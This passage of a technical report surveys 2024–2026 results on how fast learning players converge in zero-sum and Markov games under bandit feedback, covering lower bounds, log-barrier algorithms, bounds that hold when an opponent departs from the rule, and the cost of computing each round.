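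$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac{\delta}{3} - 2\delta\varepsilon \qquad \text{and} \qquad \tfrac12 - \tfrac{\delta}{3}.$$

The unknown $\varepsilon$ appears only multiplied by $\delta$. When the y-player plays its equilibrium strategy exactly, the x-player learns nothing about its own.

To tell $\varepsilon$ from $-\varepsilon$, the x-player needs the sum of $(\delta_t \varepsilon)^2$ over the rounds to reach some constant. If $\delta_t$ stayed large, the x-player could detect an $\varepsilon$ of order $T^{-1/2}$. But the duality gap is at least proportional to $|\delta_t|$, so $\delta_t$ has to shrink for the players to converge. If it shrinks like $t^{-1/4}$, the sum of $\delta_t^2$ is of order $\sqrt T$, and the x-player can detect only an $\varepsilon$ of order $T^{-1/4}$. If the y-player converged faster, the x-player would learn even more slowly.

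The exact limit depends on how we measure convergence, because the strategies are random. The limit for the expected gap in round $t$ is $t^{-1/3}$. Under this measure, the players can use a large $\delta$ in a random fraction $t^{-1/3}$ of rounds, which adds only $t^{-1/3}$ to the expected gap but gives the x-player much more information than a small $\delta$ in every round. The root-mean-square gap counts rare large gaps more heavily, and its limit is $t^{-1/4}$. The average strategies can approach equilibrium faster than either limit, at $t^{-1/2}$, because this doesn't require good play in every round.

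Coordination alone can't avoid this, because the theorem holds even if the players share random numbers and a planner chooses both mixed strategies. The theorem does assume that nobody observes the action the y-player draws. This assumption is slightly artificial, because in a real game the y-player sees its own action and could pass on information through unusual choices of strategy. Fiegel and colleagues consider it reasonable because the y-player in this example already knows its equilibrium strategy.

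Their own 2025 algorithms with matching guarantees in every round need a little coordination. In one of them, the players either both explore, by running a standard bandit algorithm, or both play its current average. To explore in the same rounds, they share one random number drawn before the game. *Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier* (Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the gap is of order $t^{-1/4}$ in every round $t$, up to a logarithmic factor.

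Each player in the 2026 method runs mirror descent on estimated losses. A player that draws an action with probability $p$ and loses $\ell$ records an estimate of $\ell/p$ for that action and zero for the others. These estimates are right on average but can be huge when $p$ is small. The method therefore uses a log barrier, $-\sum_i \log x_i$, which grows without limit as any probability approaches zero. The barrier's weight falls roughly like $t^{-1/4}$. The paper doesn't calculate the constants but describes the theoretical ones as likely to be large.

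*Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics* (Maiti, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same rate for general convex strategy sets, but its players observe the expected payoff of the two mixed strategies rather than the payoff of two drawn actions. When both players of matching pennies toss fair coins, these players see exactly 0, while ordinary bandit players see a win or a loss. The lower bound relies on the randomness of those wins and losses, so the matching exponents don't show that this method is optimal. Maiti and colleagues say that results for the two kinds of feedback aren't directly comparable.

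### Seeing the opponent's actions

In *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games*, Hait, Li and colleagues (2026) let both players see the drawn actions as well as the noisy payoff after each round. With only this added information, the gap of the current strategies is, with high probability, of order $t^{-1/2}$ in every round $t$, up to logarithms. Previously, this rate was possible only for average strategies.

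Their algorithm also coordinates the players without messages. Each player averages the payoffs it has seen for each pair of actions to estimate the matrix as $\hat A$. Both players have the same data, so their estimates are identical. At the start of rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, each solves the game with payoff $x^\top \hat A y$ and a log barrier for each strategy, then plays its own half of the solution until the next update. Hait and colleagues remark that whether this counts as independent learning depends on the definition. In this report's terms, it is a joint computation that each player carries out privately.

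The extra information isn't enough without a good rule for exploring. Hait and colleagues analyse a simpler method that plays the equilibrium of the estimated matrix mixed with some uniform exploration, and their bound for it is only of order $t^{-1/4}$. The difficulty is that the gap of one pair of actions depends on the payoffs of other pairs. They illustrate it with

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & -\varepsilon \\ 0 & \varepsilon & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

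The pair (third row, third column) has a gap of $2\varepsilon$. To estimate $\varepsilon$, the players have to try the second row against the third column or the third row against the second column, each of which has a gap of $1 + \varepsilon$. The log barrier keeps some probability on such pairs without letting that probability grow too large.

The new method had a lower gap over ten million rounds than five alternatives in experiments on two security games, with matrices of 61 by 21 and 39 by 35. The alternatives included the simple method and one algorithm from each of the two papers by Fiegel and colleagues. The new method's bound grows with the square of the number of actions, which Hait and colleagues suspect is more than necessary.

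Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, gaps of $t^{-1/4}$ add up to a total gap of about 42,000, while gaps of $t^{-1/2}$ add up to about 2,000. Hait and colleagues cite methods that achieved a total gap of order $\sqrt T$ with this information before the 2026 algorithm did, but those methods still played badly in occasional rounds.

Independent learners can also match the $t^{-1/4}$ rate in Markov games, where the players' actions determine which game they face next. *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (Zhang, 2026) proves this for players who don't see each other's actions or share a random seed, provided every state is reachable in bounded expected time whatever they do. The previous rate under the same assumptions was slightly slower than $t^{-1/9}$.

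### An opponent who departs from the rule

Every bound below $\sqrt T$ on a player's ordinary regret in a fixed game relies on how the opponent behaves. Against any opponent, adaptive optimistic learners and the two-layer method of Zhang and colleagues still guarantee regret of order $\sqrt T$, up to logarithms. Yu and Zhao (2026), in *A Simple and Unified Method for Gradient-Variation Regret*, remove the logarithm for one such method in bilinear games. They add to each round's loss a penalty for moving away from the previous strategy. The penalty gives the player's regret bound the negative movement term that the optimistic cancellation needs, even if the underlying algorithm doesn't supply one. If both players follow the rule, the sum of their regrets is bounded by a constant. If one player stops following it, the other's regret is still of order $\sqrt T$.

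A fallback can be too pessimistic. Under the version by Syrgkanis and colleagues, an opponent who misbehaves early and then returns to the rule can leave the player with only the $\sqrt T$ guarantee. Tsuchiya, Ito and Luo (2024), in *Corrupted Learning Dynamics in Games*, replace it with a bound that depends on how far the players depart. If the algorithm suggests $\hat y_t$ and the y-player uses $y_t$, the y-player's total departure is

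$$C_y = \sum_{t=1}^T \|y_t - \hat y_t\|_1,$$

and $C_x$ is the same for the x-player. With adaptive learning rates, the x-player's regret is of order at most

$$\sqrt{\big(\log(mn) + C_x + C_y\big)\log m} + C_x,$$

and the square-root term never exceeds order $\sqrt{T \log m}$. The players don't need to know $C_x$ or $C_y$, and each sees only its own payoffs.

Suppose each player has ten actions and the y-player switches to a completely different strategy in 100 rounds out of a million, so that $C_y = 200$. Ignoring constants, the x-player's bound rises from about 3 to about 22, while the fallback would be about 1,500. If the x-player departs from the rule by the same amount, its bound rises by about another 200, because a player's bound grows linearly with its own departures but only with the square root of the opponent's. Both players therefore have a reason to follow the rule.

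*Scale-Invariant Fast Convergence in Games* (2026) uses the same model and, like Tsuchiya and colleagues, allows errors in the payoffs that the players observe. *Pointwise Convergence in Games with Conflicting Interest* (2025) finds that the strategies themselves still converge to a Nash equilibrium under optimistic mirror descent if the total departure over the game is finite and the equilibria are separated from one another.

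### What survives of the joint step's bound

Meng and colleagues don't analyse departures, but their proof follows one player at a time, so we can adapt it. Let $\hat y_t$ be the strategy that the x-player expected when it solved the joint problem, and $y_t$ the one that the y-player used. The x-player prepared for the losses $h_t(\cdot, \hat y_t)$ and met $f_t(\cdot, y_t)$. If no payoff or prediction has a slope above $G$, the difference between the two is at most

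$$\rho(f_t, h_t) + G\|y_t - \hat y_t\|.$$

The rest of the argument goes through with this error in place of $\rho(f_t, h_t)$. For comparison sequences within the preset path limit $\lambda$, the x-player's dynamic regret is therefore at most

$$\epsilon + 4\sum_{t=1}^T \rho(f_t, h_t) + 4G\sum_{t=1}^T \|y_t - \hat y_t\|.$$

The other bound, of order $\sqrt{(1+\lambda)T}$, doesn't change, because it doesn't depend on accurate predictions. The x-player only has to update its anchor and learning rate with the losses it actually faced. If it instead assumed that the opponent had kept to the plan, both guarantees would fail.

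This also covers unintentional errors. If the outputs of the two players' solvers differ by one millionth in every round and $G = 1$, the difference adds only 0.04 to the bound over 10,000 rounds.

In matrix games, the opponent's departures add less to the squared-error version of the bound than to the linear version. For a fixed comparison in a fixed game, the amount they add grows like the square root of the opponent's total departure, as it does for Tsuchiya and colleagues. Take $f(x, y) = xy$ with both strategies between $-1$ and $1$, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0$. If the y-player jumps from one end of the interval to the other in 100 rounds, the linear bound is about 800 and the square-root bound is about 113.

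The path limits determine how well the x-player is protected when the y-player ignores the plan. Suppose that in the same game the y-player always plays 1, so the x-player's best reply is $-1$. The joint step soon predicts that the y-player will choose $-1$, the y-player's own best reply, which pulls the x-player away from the right strategy. With both path limits at zero, each error lowers the learning rate, and the x-player's regret over 10,000 rounds is about 230. Raising both limits to 20,000, as the total-gap guarantee requires, keeps the rate so high that the x-player remains near 0 and its regret is about 10,000.

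Adding ADER solves this problem, provided the x-player weights its two experts by what each would have lost against the strategy the y-player actually played. The x-player's regret then stays of order $\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors.

No method can keep the total gap small against an opponent who departs from it for long, because the gap includes what the opponent could have gained by playing better. With the path limits at zero, the x-player in the example wins about 9,770 of a possible 10,000, yet the duality gap is close to 2 in most rounds. Since a large total gap may come entirely from the opponent's poor play, a player worried about departures is better served by measuring its own regret.

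### The cost of a round

An independent learner receives one number for each of its actions and updates that action's probability. With 1,000 actions, a Hedge step takes a few thousand operations. For a game of a million rounds, the two-layer method runs about ten learners, each with a weight for every action, which takes perhaps ten times as much computation.

A joint player has to process the whole matrix. If both players have 1,000 actions, the matrix has a million entries. Each pass through the joint problem multiplies the matrix by both strategies, which takes about two million multiplications. At a moderate learning rate, ten passes give a very accurate solution, using about 20 million multiplications per round. At higher rates, the passes converge more slowly or not at all, and the players need a more elaborate solver.

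The method also uses high rates when it works best, since only prediction errors lower them. For the version with ADER, the solver's guarantee gets worse as the rates rise. On $xy$ with $T = 10{,}000$ and an accumulated error of 2, a tenfold improvement in accuracy is guaranteed only after about 250,000 steps, and this assumes that the system is monotone, which is not always true. In practice, players in a stable game could start from the last round's solution and probably finish much sooner.

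They can also solve the game less often. Hait and colleagues' players solve only 20 minimax problems in a million rounds, because in a fixed game only the estimate changes. In a drifting game, the players can calculate how much solving less often raises the bound on the total gap. In the earlier example, where matrix entries changed by at most 0.001 per round, solving every tenth round means using matrices one to ten rounds old. This saves nine tenths of the computation but raises the bound over 10,000 rounds from about 20 to about 110.
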